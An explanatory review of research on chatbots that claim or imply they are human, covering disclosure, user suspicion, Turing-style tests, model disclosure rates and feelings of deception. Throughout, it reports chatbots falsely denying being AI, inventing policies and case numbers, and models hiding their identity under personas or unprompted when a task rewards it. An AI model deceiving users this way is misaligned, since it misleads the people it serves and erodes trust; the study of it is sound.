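# Chatbots that claim to be human: feelings of deception, anger, frustration and later trust

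## What it means for a chatbot to claim to be human

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in text or speech. Companies use chatbots to answer customers and to sell, and many people talk to them for companionship. Some chatbots tell users that they are human, and others let users assume it. Researchers in psychology, marketing and computer science study how users begin to doubt that a chatbot is human, when they conclude that they have been misled, whether they become angry or frustrated, and how much trust they have afterwards. They also study the drawbacks of disclosure, because a chatbot that says what it is may seem less human, and people may then like it less or take its advice less often.

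### Four ways to mislead a customer

Suppose a customer opens a shop's chat window to ask about a missing parcel. After three quick, friendly replies, she types, "Are you a real person?" The chatbot may already have misled her in either of two ways, and its answer can mislead her in two more.

A chatbot may say nothing about what it is, so that no sentence on the user's screen is false. She assumes that a person is typing, and the deployer (the company or person who puts the chatbot in front of users) lets her. If she later complains, her complaint is about an omission, and unless a disclosure law applies, the deployer can easily reply that she could have asked sooner.

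A chatbot can also imply that it is human without saying so, as when the chat window shows the name Emma and a photograph of a woman in a headset. Somebody at the company chose the name and the photograph, and the customer can hold that choice against them. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant, encountered a chatbot with only a human name. They asked support why the program kept logging them out, and received an email signed "Sam" that attributed the problem to a new login policy. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the policy did not exist and that no human was behind the email. In Goldman's account, Sam never claims to be a person; the signature alone implied it. Some users cancelled, others complained about the lack of transparency, and the company got the blame. According to eWeek, Cursor now labels support replies written by its AI. The term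 "undisclosed chatbot" covers chatbots with human names, like Sam and Emma, as well as nameless ones that don't say what they are.

When a customer asks whether a chatbot is human, it can dodge the question. Gros, Li and Yu (2021), in *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset*, put a hundred phrasings of "Are you a robot?" to voice assistants. Amazon's Alexa sometimes likened itself to the Aurora Borealis, and Google Assistant sometimes replied that it could "talk the talk". Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure by Design*, recorded a language model answering, "Nah, I don't really 'identify' as anything." A dodge gives the customer no false statement to quote, but her question is in the transcript, so the deployer can no longer argue that she didn't care whether she was talking to a human.

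The last possibility is that the chatbot answers yes. This is a false human claim, a statement by a chatbot that it is a person or a denial that it is an AI. Gausen and colleagues recorded those too ("No, I'm Marcus"). The transcript then contains a false answer to her question, and the deployer can only argue that nobody told the chatbot to say it. That may be true. NDTV, citing an investigation by the magazine *Wired* in 2024, reported that a sales and support voice bot from the firm Bland AI could lie about being human without instructions to do so.

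I doubt that the defence gets a company far, and a Canadian case suggests why.

Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a refund that the airline did not offer. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this. In the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026), Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, concludes more broadly that a business is responsible for its system's statements. The ruling concerned a refund, so it applies to a chatbot's claims about its identity only by analogy.

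Onlookers trust a non-answer about as little as a lie. Gros and colleagues asked 96 crowd workers to rate the trustworthiness of replies in short exchanges from 1 to 7. "I am human" averaged 2.3 and "Sorry, I don't know" 2.5, while the Aurora line averaged 3.6 and "I am a chatbot" 5.8. The raters saw the label "Chatbot" beside the speaker, so they knew at once that the claim to be human was false. Their scores therefore don't measure how people react when they believe the claim and find out later.

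### Levels of pretence

*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) borrows a division of deception into "hiding the truth" and "showing the false". A chatbot hides the truth if it stays silent about what it is or dodges the question. Emma's photograph is an example of showing the false, as is answering yes when asked if it is human. The paper's own framework grades a system by what it claims about itself.

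| Level | What the system claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | Nothing human | A robot vacuum cleaner that does not speak |
| 1 (transparent) | A humanlike manner, with reminders that it is a machine | "I am just a robot" |
| 2 (implicit) | Also agency, meaning goals and actions of its own, with no reminder | A fitness coach: "I believe in you! Keep going!" |
| 3 (explicit) | Also selfhood: feelings, desires, a lasting identity | A companion app that claims to love and miss its users |

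Each level includes the claims of the one below it, and a single sentence can move a system up or down. A vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!" moves to Level 3. If it then adds that it is a robot and cannot love things, it returns to Level 1. Babel and colleagues want Level 1 as the standard for most uses and would permit Level 3 only in rare cases, such as preventing a suicide, with the user's prior consent. They present the framework as a preliminary draft, which they argue from earlier literature and which has not yet been tested on users.

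The levels fit false human claims imperfectly because they are based on the inner states a system claims to have rather than what users believe it is. Replika, the companion app in the last row, is at Level 3 even though its users chose an AI. A support bot that says "Yes, I'm a person" but never mentions a feeling has no obvious place in the table.

### Being deceived and feeling deceived

The customer with the missing parcel may get her refund and never learn that Emma is a chatbot. The deployer has deceived her, but she doesn't resent it because she doesn't know.

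A chatbot's pretence of being human can bother people even when they don't seem to believe it. RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026) reports callers' complaints about Olive, the AI assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths. When one caller gave a date of birth, "it started rambling about how its mother was born in the same year". Another objected to "fake banter" and "fake typing sounds", and wrote that the call was enough to make them hate Olive. A third person said that Olive "kept claiming to be a real person" to their mother. Woolworths replied that a team member had written the birthday lines several years earlier, and that it had now removed them. The first two callers hardly seem to have taken Olive for a woman, since one wrote "it" and the other recognised the typing as fake.

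Users can feel tricked even when a company labels its chatbot as an AI, because they may overlook the label. Gausen and colleagues note that the chat pages of Claude and Character.AI carry their AI notices in small type.

The feeling of deception, which researchers also call perceived deception, is a user's judgement that somebody deliberately misled them, together with the emotion that accompanies it. It need not concern identity. CX Foundation (2026) describes a user who told a customer-facing AI agent, "I have a feeling I'm being lied to". The agent supplied a case number and later admitted making it up. A questionnaire item such as "I felt deceived" would not distinguish between an invented case number and an invented name.

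It is also hard to say whether a chatbot deceives "deliberately." The researcher Jaques told KIRO 7 that a fake ticket number is a "fully valid solution" for a system whose training rewards satisfying people. If so, nobody planned the lie, though the user may still believe someone did. Babel and colleagues define deception as a deliberate act but elsewhere count unintentional humanlike design as deception.

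Some users never learn whether they were dealing with a person or an AI. RNZ (2026) carried a reporter's account of sending questions to Aavegotchi, a crypto game company, and getting a detailed answer within ten seconds, signed by a community liaison called Alex Rivera. When the reporter asked whether Rivera was an AI bot, the reply was no, with the assurance that "a human member of the Aavegotchi core team" had written it. If software wrote that, it was a false claim to be human, but a person could have written the same words, in which case the reporter was doubting a real human being. The reporter was left with suspicion, an uncertain belief that the partner is an AI presented as a person. Discovery comes when the user is sure that the partner was an AI. Exposure is discovery through a third party, such as a newspaper, rather than through the chatbot or its deployer.

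### What researchers measure

Most of the evidence consists of ratings that people give after a conversation. Perceived humanness is how much the partner seems like a person, regardless of what the user believes it is, so a user who knows that a voice is synthetic can still rate it as very human. Babel and colleagues distinguish two sources of such ratings: humanlikeness, which designers build in, and anthropomorphism, which the user supplies.

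Social presence is the sense of being with another social being in a conversation. It often increases with perceived humanness, but a recorded greeting can sound entirely human without making the caller feel that someone is there.

Anger and frustration overlap in everyday speech, and questionnaires sometimes mix them. People feel anger towards someone they hold responsible for a wrong, and it brings an urge to confront or punish. They feel frustration when something stops them from doing what they want, even if no one is to blame. Cursor's users had reason to be frustrated when the logouts began and angry when they learned about Sam.

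In real cases, users tend to be reacting to both incompetence and dishonesty. Texas A&M (2026) reports on a study of hotel-booking chatbots, led by Babak Taheri, in which people reacted worst when the chatbot seemed inaccurate or unreliable, deceptive or intrusive. Since incompetence and dishonesty both caused discomfort, a user's annoyance is weak evidence that the chatbot's pretence of being human caused it. A humanlike persona can also make an ordinary failure feel worse. Gal argues that a warm persona raises expectations and that customers resent its failures more than those of a plainly mechanical system. Psychologists call a gap between expected and actual behaviour an expectancy violation.

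Trust is the willingness to rely on someone who could let you down. A customer may stop believing anything Emma writes but keep shopping at the store because she blames the software. She may stop shopping there, as some users left Cursor. Or she may start to wonder about every stranger who texts or calls her. Gausen and colleagues warn of this last effect, in which people "default to a mode of suspicion" whenever they cannot see who is speaking, but they did not measure it. A study that measures only trust in the chatbot cannot show what happened to trust in the company or in strangers.

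### Three settings

*RealityTest* (2026), a study by British government researchers, used a survey and Reddit threads to identify three settings in which users doubt whether they are talking to a human or an AI. In service automation, an AI helps the user without clearly saying what it is. The user and the deployer want roughly the same outcome, and the stakes are low to moderate. In adversarial deception, the deployer profits from the user's mistake, as in dating fraud and financial scams. In consensual immersion, the user has chosen an AI for companionship or role-play but may become less aware of what it is as the conversations go on. The study based this last category on only seven of its 356 reports.

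The boundary between service and deception for gain depends on the deployer's intentions, which the user cannot see. In October 2026 a Chinese television programme broadcast a recording of an AI phoning someone to sell investments. According to 快科技's *AI装真人客服电话推销 机主两个问题直接戳破* (2026), the phone's owner told the caller to recite a famous classical essay and then to multiply 432.5 by 5,467. It recited the essay fluently, quickly gave the correct product, and still insisted that it was a real person. *RealityTest* classifies cold calls as service and financial scams as deception, but the person who answers such a call has no sure way to tell which it is.

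Gausen and colleagues treat "Are you a human?" as a question about identity and "Are you my girlfriend?" as a question about a role, which an AI can play without lying about what it is. This distinction works for a girlfriend or a maths tutor but less well for a therapist, because users may reasonably take a professional licence as proof that they are talking to a person. In *Consumer Advocates Demand Investigation into Blatant Deception by AI Companies* (2025), the Consumer Federation of America announced a complaint about characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio that pose as mental health professionals. Even users who choose to talk to such a character can form an important false belief.

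### From pretence to distrust

We cannot tell from Sam's case whether the human name, the invented policy or the logouts caused the damage, because all three came together. An experiment can separate them. The researcher writes two versions of one conversation that differ in only one respect, such as whether the chatbot identifies itself as an AI, and assigns each participant to one at random. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in temperament, experience and everything else, so if their anger or trust differs by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from the version they got.

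Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate variable. Suppose that identity disclosure, telling users that their partner is an AI, lowers trust. The analyst estimates how much disclosure changes perceived humanness (*a*), and how much trust varies with perceived humanness among people who saw the same version (*b*). In the simplest model, the product *a* × *b* is the part of the effect that occurs through perceived humanness, and the remainder is the direct effect. Although researchers randomly assigned people to see the disclosure or not, they did not randomly assign how human the chatbot seemed to each person. The relationship measured by *b* is therefore a correlation, and something else, such as a general liking for technology, may explain it.

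A standardised effect size lets readers compare studies that use different scales. The most common one, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If *d* is 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the higher group scores above about 69% of the lower group.

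Researchers can test the causal chain from a chatbot's claim to be human to later trust one link at a time. A deployer presents a chatbot as a person, or lets it pass for one, and the user expects a person. The user may then grow suspicious and discover the truth, or may learn it without having suspected anything. Users who judge that somebody misled them on purpose feel deceived. That feeling may turn into anger at whoever seems responsible, while an unsolved problem adds frustration, and either may lower trust in the chatbot, the deployer or online conversation generally. The chain can stop at any link, and users who never learn that they were talking to a chatbot do not come to feel deceived. Disclosing the chatbot's identity at the outset is meant to prevent these reactions, but it may reduce perceived humanness and social presence, along with any trust that depends on them.

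## How people come to suspect a chatbot, and what it says when asked

*The Study of the Application of a Keywords-based Chatbot System* describes a 2003 language-teaching website whose operators did not say whether a person or a program was replying. Some users were surprised by the chatbot's answers at first, but after about two exchanges most noticed that the replies had little to do with the conversation and concluded that no person was there. For years afterwards, users continued to recognise chatbots by their misunderstandings. *Detecting Egregious Conversations between Customers and Virtual Agents* (2017) reproduces an exchange in which the customer asks "Are you a real person?" after the chatbot has misunderstood them twice.

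Speed is an even older cue, and programmers learned early to hide it. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether machines could pass for people in writing. His imagined machine waits about thirty seconds before adding two five-digit numbers and, as *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016) points out, gets the sum wrong. Julia, a chatbot of the 1990s, paused and made typing errors. A contestant in a 1995 chatbot competition slowed his program's typing so much that one judge had time for only a question or two. The AI that rang a Chinese phone owner to sell investments multiplied suspiciously fast, but its developers could easily have built in a pause.

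### Passing for human

Language models have removed most of the misunderstanding. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen ran a three-party Turing test with nearly 500 participants. In this kind of test, a judge chats by text with a person and a machine at the same time and then says which is the person, so random guessing would be right half the time. After five minutes, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. They picked ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s, in 23%. Bergen said the models won by making mistakes as a person would, not by showing how much they knew.

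GPT-4.5 did this well only when the researchers gave it a persona, meaning a character to play and a way of writing. Without one it fell to 36%. A company that names its chatbot Emma and tells it to be chatty has already written part of a persona, so the lower figure is less reassuring for its customers. The judges also knew that one of their two partners was a machine. A customer asking about a missing parcel hasn't been warned and is thinking about the parcel, so she will presumably notice less than they did.

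Later tests mostly agree, though they are small. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, a language with less training data and a wide gap between its formal and everyday forms. Their 36 judges questioned ChatGPT 5.2 and a human respondent side by side in May 2026. Of these, 17 identified the human, 16 chose the model and three were too unsure to be counted. With so few judges, the test could have missed a modest ability to tell the two apart. It also removed two of the older cues by showing both answers at once and making the model match the length of the human's answer.

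Half of the Finnish judges began with language, looking for slang, loose grammar or missing commas as signs of a person. When they relied on such signs, they were wrong more often than right. They did somewhat better when they asked about memories and feelings or tested for known limits of AI. Flawless grammar used to suggest a machine, but a model can make mistakes when asked to. In *Detecting AI Impostors*, Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026) studied middle-school students playing a game in which they chatted anonymously with classmates and with bots imitating those classmates. Students voted out some real children for writing correctly. Over repeated games they learned to rely less on style and more on what the group had in common, and their accuracy rose even as the bots became more personalised.

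Shared knowledge may also explain why UC San Diego undergraduates did slightly better than online participants in Jones and Bergen's test, since they could quiz each other about the campus. A customer and a support agent have almost no shared knowledge to test beyond an order number. Even people who know each other well can struggle. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to imitate one of its authors from ten years of that person's messages. Friends and colleagues picked the real person over the system in only 13 of 20 rounds, a score that guessing could produce. However, the game gave them a set topic to discuss so that they couldn't identify the person by asking a personal question, such as one about last year's birthday present.

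Chatbots were less convincing in some other studies. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models judged one another in group discussions, and the models passed for human only some of the time. Speech systems were much easier to detect, at least in 2025. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues played recorded conversations to 397 people. These listeners judged nine speech systems to be human in 7% to 31% of cases, compared with 87% for real people speaking English. The systems followed the conversation almost as well as people did, but their rhythm was too regular and they rarely said "um" or took an audible breath. Listeners who knew AI well were right 79% of the time, and those who knew it least were right 64% of the time. The systems they heard are now more than a year old, so callers today may find it harder to tell.

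### When the suspect is a person

People can show all of these cues too. *Are you an AI?* (Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) examined 75,777 WhatsApp conversations with an Indian crisis helpline. The counsellors were all human, and the helpline's rules barred them from using AI. Clients suspected an AI in 0.8% of conversations in June 2024 and in 2.6% by March 2025, usually in the first half of the conversation. They most often became suspicious when a counsellor did not directly answer a question. The next most common triggers were repetitive replies, impersonal replies and long waits, so slow replies can apparently raise suspicion as well as fast ones.

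A language model inferred these triggers from the transcripts; they are not clients' own explanations, and some clients may have been reacting to the labelled automatic messages that open many of the chats. The list is still plausible, because counsellors who handle several chats at once and follow a standard intake script will be slow and repetitive. Callers also mistake call centre agents for machines. Slashdot's *Call Center Workers Are Tired of Being Mistaken for AI* quotes a Bloomberg report about Jessica Lindsey, an agent whose callers have already struggled through an automated menu. When she starts reading from a client-approved script, they take her for another machine.

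Suspicion is poor evidence of whether someone is talking to a chatbot or a person, because people can fail to suspect a chatbot with a good persona and can wrongly suspect a tired employee with a bad script.

### How people try to find out

The UK's AI Security Institute surveyed 503 people for *RealityTest*, chosen to represent the British population, and 62.6% said they had at some time been unsure whether they were dealing with a person or an AI. About nine in ten of the experiences they described came from customer service, and shops were the largest group.

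The researchers then asked 784 other people, from 49 countries, to imagine conversations of this sort. In one, "Charlie" texts on behalf of a children's charity, replies almost instantly and has a reassuring answer to every hesitation about a monthly donation. Participants typed or recorded what they would say to find out whether Charlie was human or an AI. Each did this for four situations, in English, Spanish, French, Hindi or Mandarin, and the researchers sorted the 3,152 responses by strategy.

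| What people did | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 30.9% | "Are you human or an AI chatbot?" |
| Asked about the partner's life or background | 18.0% | "Are you married?" |
| Asked for something an AI might be unable to do | 10.7% | "Can we video call?" |
| Tried to trip an AI up | 3.2% | "Give me a cupcake recipe." |
| Did not probe | 37.3% | Carried on, checked the story or broke off |

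Only 31% asked directly, although the instructions told everyone to find out. The true share could be higher, because some people in the last row wrote things like "I would ask if it was an AI", which describes a direct question without asking it. It could also be lower, because people might hesitate to ask a real person, who could take offence, more than they would an imaginary Charlie.

People are probably reluctant to ask directly partly because they fear giving offence. Participants asked directly less often in the dating scenarios and more often requested something like a video call. *RealityTest* suggests that a blunt question might insult a genuine match, though the study didn't ask participants for their reasons. One of the Reddit threads collected for the paper is titled "Girl thought I was an AI bot and ghosted me". Direct questions were most common in customer service, where there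 is less risk of offending someone.

Fraud needs another explanation, since few people worry about insulting a swindler. Someone who doubts Charlie mainly wants to know whether the charity is real, because being robbed by a human would be just as bad as being robbed by a chatbot. Checking the charity or leaving the conversation therefore makes more sense than asking about AI. An impostor can also simply deny being an AI, and a video call is harder to fake than a written denial.

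### What chatbots answer

Gausen and colleagues propose "disclosure by design", under which a chatbot would always say clearly that it is an AI when a user asks whether it is one. They want developers to build this into the model itself, because a label on a web page disappears when another company puts the model behind its own chat window or telephone number. Disclosing only when asked also spares people who enjoy role-play from constant reminders. But the proposal protects only users who are suspicious and willing to ask, and the responses collected for *RealityTest* suggest that many are not.

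Current models don't meet the standard either. *RealityTest* put people's direct questions to 17 text models and six speech models, each playing a role such as a bank's support agent. The share of replies disclosing that the model was an AI ranged from 8% to 92% across the text models and from 10% to 57% across the speech models. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed in 13% of replies and its later GPT-5.1 in 86%, so models from the same company can differ widely. The four models tested in both text and speech disclosed one to ten percentage points less often in speech, though the spoken questions differed from the written ones.

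A reply counted as disclosure only if the model plainly said what it was. The other replies included both evasions and false claims to be human, so a model with a disclosure rate of 8% did not necessarily lie in all of the other 92%.

The wording of the question accounted for more of the variation in disclosure than the choice of model did (26% against 18% in text, and 37% against 10% in speech). Even Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed that it was an AI less than half the time in response to some phrasings. If two customers ask the same chatbot what they think is the same question, it may tell only one of them that it is an AI.

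The deployer's instructions can outweigh both. The researchers took the three models of each kind that disclosed most often and varied their instructions. These models disclosed that they were AIs in 75% to 91% of replies when given no role, 52% to 78% when given a role, and 3% to 27% when told to conceal it. Gausen and colleagues had found the same pattern in earlier tests, where disclosure was often high under neutral instructions, fell during role-play and almost vanished under orders to conceal.

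When users ask about a chatbot's expertise, it is less likely to acknowledge being an AI if it has been given a professional role. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, gave sixteen models with publicly available weights either neutral instructions or the biography of a neurosurgeon, financial adviser, small business owner or classical musician. Each model was then asked four questions about its knowledge, starting with how it had acquired it. Under neutral instructions, 99.8% to 99.9% of replies acknowledged in some way that they came from an AI, compared with 36.2% under the professional personas. On the first question, the figure was 35.4% for the financial adviser and only 3.8% for the neurosurgeon. In one reply, the neurosurgeon persona described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations.

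Nobody in that study asked, "Are you an AI?", and a reply counted as non-disclosure if it didn't mention the subject. The 36.2% therefore doesn't measure how often models lie when asked directly. It is relevant to the people in *RealityTest* who asked about their partner's life or background, including some who wanted to see credentials. A detailed account of a surgical residency is likely to sound like proof of a human being, so asking such questions can leave users more convinced that they are talking to a person.

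Diep also tried to fix the problem without removing the role. Adding the sentence "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon's instructions raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to put honesty first raised it only to 26.2%, and telling the model that it was playing a role lowered it to 12.4%. The models could evidently disclose while keeping the role, but a general demand for honesty rarely led them to do so. Deployers can easily try adding the sentence about true nature, although it did not help every model. Disclosure rose by more than ten percentage points in twelve of the sixteen models and fell by eight in one.

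Models may also claim to be human without being told to. In *Is This a Bot?*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Wynne tested eight leading models as agents. All eight obeyed explicit orders to hide that they were AIs. Without such orders, seven still claimed to be human when the task rewarded it. This conflicts less with Diep's near-perfect neutral scores than it seems to, because his neutral models had nothing to gain from pretending, while a sales chatbot often has something to gain.

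Wynne's result also weakens the defence that nobody told the chatbot to lie. It suggests that a chatbot can falsely claim to be human simply because a company gave it a goal that a human would find easier to reach and no instructions about identity. Deployers can now hardly call such claims unforeseeable.

### What the answer does to a suspicion

If the chatbot says it is an AI, it confirms the user's suspicion. She can generally believe the answer, because a human agent has almost no reason to give it. She may still resent that the chatbot didn't tell her earlier, but she doesn't also have a false answer to resent.

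She learns much less from a denial, since a person and a lying chatbot would both give one. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that her partner is a person or an AI, that people always say they are human, and that a share *d* of chatbots say so too. After hearing "I'm human", she should put the probability of an AI at *d*/(1 + *d*). That is about 9% if one chatbot in ten lies, which is low enough to settle the matter for most purposes, but about 47% if nine in ten lie, in which case she has learned almost nothing. Each chatbot that falsely claims to be human therefore makes a truthful answer from someone like Lindsey weaker evidence.

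Dodging the question leaves people suspicious and often seems to irritate them. In the helpline conversations that Shah and colleagues studied, 182 counsellors returned to the client's problem without addressing the doubt, and 52% of their clients kept pressing, left or showed frustration. Another 975 counsellors offered reassurance, after which 55% of their clients seemed less suspicious and a further 28% moved on. The difference is large, but the counsellors chose how to reply, so the clients they tried to reassure may have been easier to satisfy in the first place.

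Those reassurances were true, but a chatbot can type "I assure you; this is not ai!" just as a counsellor did, and a client who believes it has no reason to react differently. A false claim to be human is therefore tempting for anyone who wants the conversation to continue, because in the short run it probably works better than avoiding the question.

A false claim to be human does its harm later, if the user discovers the truth. A customer who never asked whether Emma was human may partly blame herself for assuming so. If she asked and Emma said yes, she remembers raising the doubt and accepting the answer, and the company has now lied to her instead of only staying silent. How she comes to resent the lie depends on what she thinks the motive was. Even a denial that the user doesn't believe can become public, as it did when the reporter who doubted Alex Rivera of Aavegotchi published the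 reply.

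## How suspicion becomes a feeling of being deceived

Suppose the customer with the missing parcel asks Emma whether she is a real person, and Emma replies, "Yes, I've been on the team for six years." Emma promises to ring the depot. The customer had meant to demand a refund, but she agrees to wait another week, and she mentions that the parcel is a birthday present for a daughter she seldom sees. A few days later she reads in a newspaper that Emma is a chatbot.

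Her feeling of deception can come from four things. She held a false belief. Somebody intended her to hold it. The pretence benefited the shop, which kept her money for another week. It also changed what she did, because she would not have waited or talked about her daughter if she had known that Emma was a machine. Changing one detail of the story at a time shows how much each contributes.

### Taking the case apart

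If the customer had read in the chat window that Emma was an AI, she would have learned nothing new from the newspaper. But the complaints about Woolworths' Olive suggest that people can also resent a pretence they see through. In *Customer Service Chatbots*, van der Goot, Hafkamp and Dankfort (2021) interviewed 24 people in the Netherlands and had each use two real customer service chatbots, without saying that these were chatbots. At the end, two people still thought they had been writing to humans, though one of them, aged 78, had begun to wonder ("I HOPE it is a person!"). The other 22 had worked it out sooner or later.

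Some of these chatbots had human names and pictures. Some interviewees found these cosy and others didn't care, but a third group thought they were a trick and a sign that the company wasn't taking customers seriously. A cook who used a chatbot named Iris laughed at first about "robot Iris" and said she hardly looked at the smiling icon. Later she said that the company had made a mistake with it, because Iris was distant and inefficient. She knew Iris was a robot, so her complaint is closer to feeling insulted than to feeling fooled. The interviewees who were annoyed by the human names and pictures became even more negative when a chatbot failed to answer their question.

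Suppose the shop had not intended to deceive the customer. It had put an AI notice above the chat, but a fault kept the notice from loading on her phone, and she never asked Emma anything. She would hold the same false belief and wait the same extra week, but would probably call it a mistake rather than deception.

Experiments with money suggest that people care a great deal about this difference. Wilkinson-Ryan (2009), in *The Sucker Norm*, reviews several that use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In a 1995 experiment by Blount, most people would accept any offer if a computer picked the split at random, but they were much more likely to refuse anything far below half if the other player picked it. In a later experiment, players usually rejected two dollars out of ten if the proposer could have offered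 five, but accepted it more often if the proposer's only alternative was to give away eight and keep two.

The second experiment fits Emma's case well. A shop can put "AI assistant" under a chatbot's name at almost no cost, and customers know this. Like the proposer who could have offered five, the shop had a fair option and did not choose it.

The shop's self-interest is harder to remove, because a company rarely pretends that its chatbot is human for the customer's sake. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, 2024) comes closest, with a story about a kind lie. In the study, 498 people each read one of three short stories about robots. They said whether the robot's behaviour was deceptive, rated how deceptive it was from 0 to 100, and rated their approval from −100 to 100. They could also name anyone else who had behaved deceptively.

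| Story | Called it deceptive | Deceptiveness | Approval | Blamed nobody else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's that her dead husband will be home soon | 55% | 62.4 | +22.7 | 79% |
| A cleaning robot in a holiday home secretly films a guest | 73% | 78.3 | −74.6 | 20% |
| A robot working in a shop complains of soreness it cannot feel, and a colleague lets it stop | 55% | 60.4 | −39.3 | 75% |

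Readers found the lie about the husband about as deceptive as the robot's complaint about sore muscles, but on average they approved of the lie and disapproved of the complaint. Those who defended the lie mostly said that it spared the woman pain or prevented harm. A kind motive seems to remove most of the objection to a lie without making it seem much less deceptive.

The comparison is loose because the stories differ in setting, stakes and victim as well as motive. The readers were also onlookers who knew the truth from the start, and none of the robots claimed to be human.

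People also consider harmless tricks deceptive. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), a robot handed things over either plainly or with the teasing feints of a Turkish ice-cream seller. People found the teasing version more enjoyable but far more deceptive, and they rated the teasing robot as less reliable and less ethical.

Finally, suppose that the customer asked Emma only for a tracking number and got the right one. She may think less of the shop when she reads the newspaper, but she did nothing for Emma that she would not have done for a machine. In the earlier example, the extra week and the remark about her daughter give her something to resent. She can claim back the money that the week cost her, but she may mind the remark more, even though it caused no loss that she could put in a complaint.

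### What a denial tells the customer

A shop may have left its chatbot unlabelled for many innocent reasons. It may have bought the chat software with Emma already in it, or nobody may have thought about labels. A customer who learns that an unlabelled chatbot isn't human therefore has to guess whether the shop meant to deceive, and a generous customer can assume it was careless.

If the chatbot answers "Yes, I've been on the team for six years", the customer has much less reason to be charitable. Suppose she saw no label and thinks the shop is as likely to be careless as to be misleading her on purpose. Suppose also that, when customers ask, chatbots deny being an AI half the time at misleading companies and one time in twenty at careless ones. A denial is then ten times as likely from a misleading company, so she should now put the chance of bad intent at about 91%. These figures are invented,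 but the conclusion depends only on denials being much more common at companies where somebody wants them.

That condition may not hold. Careless companies may have lying chatbots too, since most of the models that Wynne tested lied without orders when lying was useful. If their chatbots denied being an AI three times in ten, the same denial would raise the chance of bad intent only to about 63%. The customer could easily be wrong to conclude that the shop planned the lie, but she is unlikely to know about Wynne's tests and knows only that she asked a plain question and got a false answer.

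If she accepted the shop's defence that nobody told Emma to lie, she might accuse it of negligence instead of deceit, but she would probably still be angry.

### Guessing at the motive

Customers are used to guessing sellers' motives. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people build knowledge of persuaders' goals and tactics, and use it to cope with sales attempts and revise their opinion of the seller. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) reports that the model has since become more important. Once the customer sees Emma's name as a tactic rather than a courtesy, she sees the photograph and the claim of six years on the team differently too. She may also come to doubt the promise to ring the depot, even if the chatbot really did pass her case on.

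People don't always use this knowledge. According to the course notes *Persuasion and attitude change*, Campbell and Kirmani (2000) found that whether people use it depends on how easily an ulterior motive comes to mind and how much attention they have to spare.

Customers can easily think of a motive when a customer service chatbot tries to persuade them. The people van der Goot and colleagues interviewed repeatedly said that companies use chatbots to save on staff. A 64-year-old who had worked in human resources was certain of it, because he had lost his own last job to cost cutting. Interviewees generally thought that companies had introduced chatbots more for their own benefit than for the customer's, although some saw them as a service or a sign of innovation. A customer who already believes that companies use chatbots to save money can readily conclude, when she finds out about Emma,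 that the shop wanted to save a salary and hoped she wouldn't notice.

During the chat, the customer's attention is on the parcel and the birthday, and she is glad of Emma's suspiciously quick replies. She only has time to wonder about them afterwards. This may be why people can have a suspicion for days without feeling deceived, and then suddenly feel it.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for a week. The volunteers did not know that one partner was a language model instructed to deny being an AI. Some doubted at times that this partner was human, usually because it knew so much, but nearly all of them decided it was a person. When the model forgot somebody's name, an apology for being forgetful was enough to settle any doubt. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of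 the 22 correctly identified which.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* attributes this mainly to hindsight, in which oddities that people once explained away come to seem like obvious signs of a machine. Hindsight probably played a part, but the question had also become easier. During the week, the volunteers had no particular reason to think that either partner was artificial. Afterwards, they knew that exactly one was, and they only had to choose the less human of the two. Either way, the old clues look obvious after the discovery, and the customer who remembers how fast Emma typed wonders how she missed it.

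### Feeling like a fool

That question starts a second feeling, which she directs at herself. In *Feeling Duped*, Vohs, Baumeister and Chin (2007) describe feeling duped as an unpleasant response to the perception that someone has taken advantage of us, partly through our own decisions. They class it as a self-conscious emotion, along with embarrassment and shame, and say it carries a threat of self-blame. Vohs told Popular Science, in *The sucker's dilemma*, that people who feel duped "see an element of themselves in what occurred".

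Wilkinson-Ryan illustrates the difference with lottery tickets. Someone who buys a real ticket and loses has had bad luck, but someone who loses the same money on a fake ticket feels like a sucker for willingly handing it to a swindler. Other people tend to see the buyer as a sucker too, and feel scorn as well as pity. Regret adds to the humiliation, since the buyer can easily imagine having walked past the seller.

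The customer can't blame herself for not asking whether Emma was human, but she can still wonder why she believed the answer. One volunteer in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* also asked and believed the answer. The volunteer suspected that the partner was an AI because his answers were so nice and caring, asked whether he was using AI to write them, and accepted his explanation that he was typing between work projects. After the reveal, the volunteer wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." This reaction is closer to shock and loss than to anger, and it contains no accusation against the researchers.

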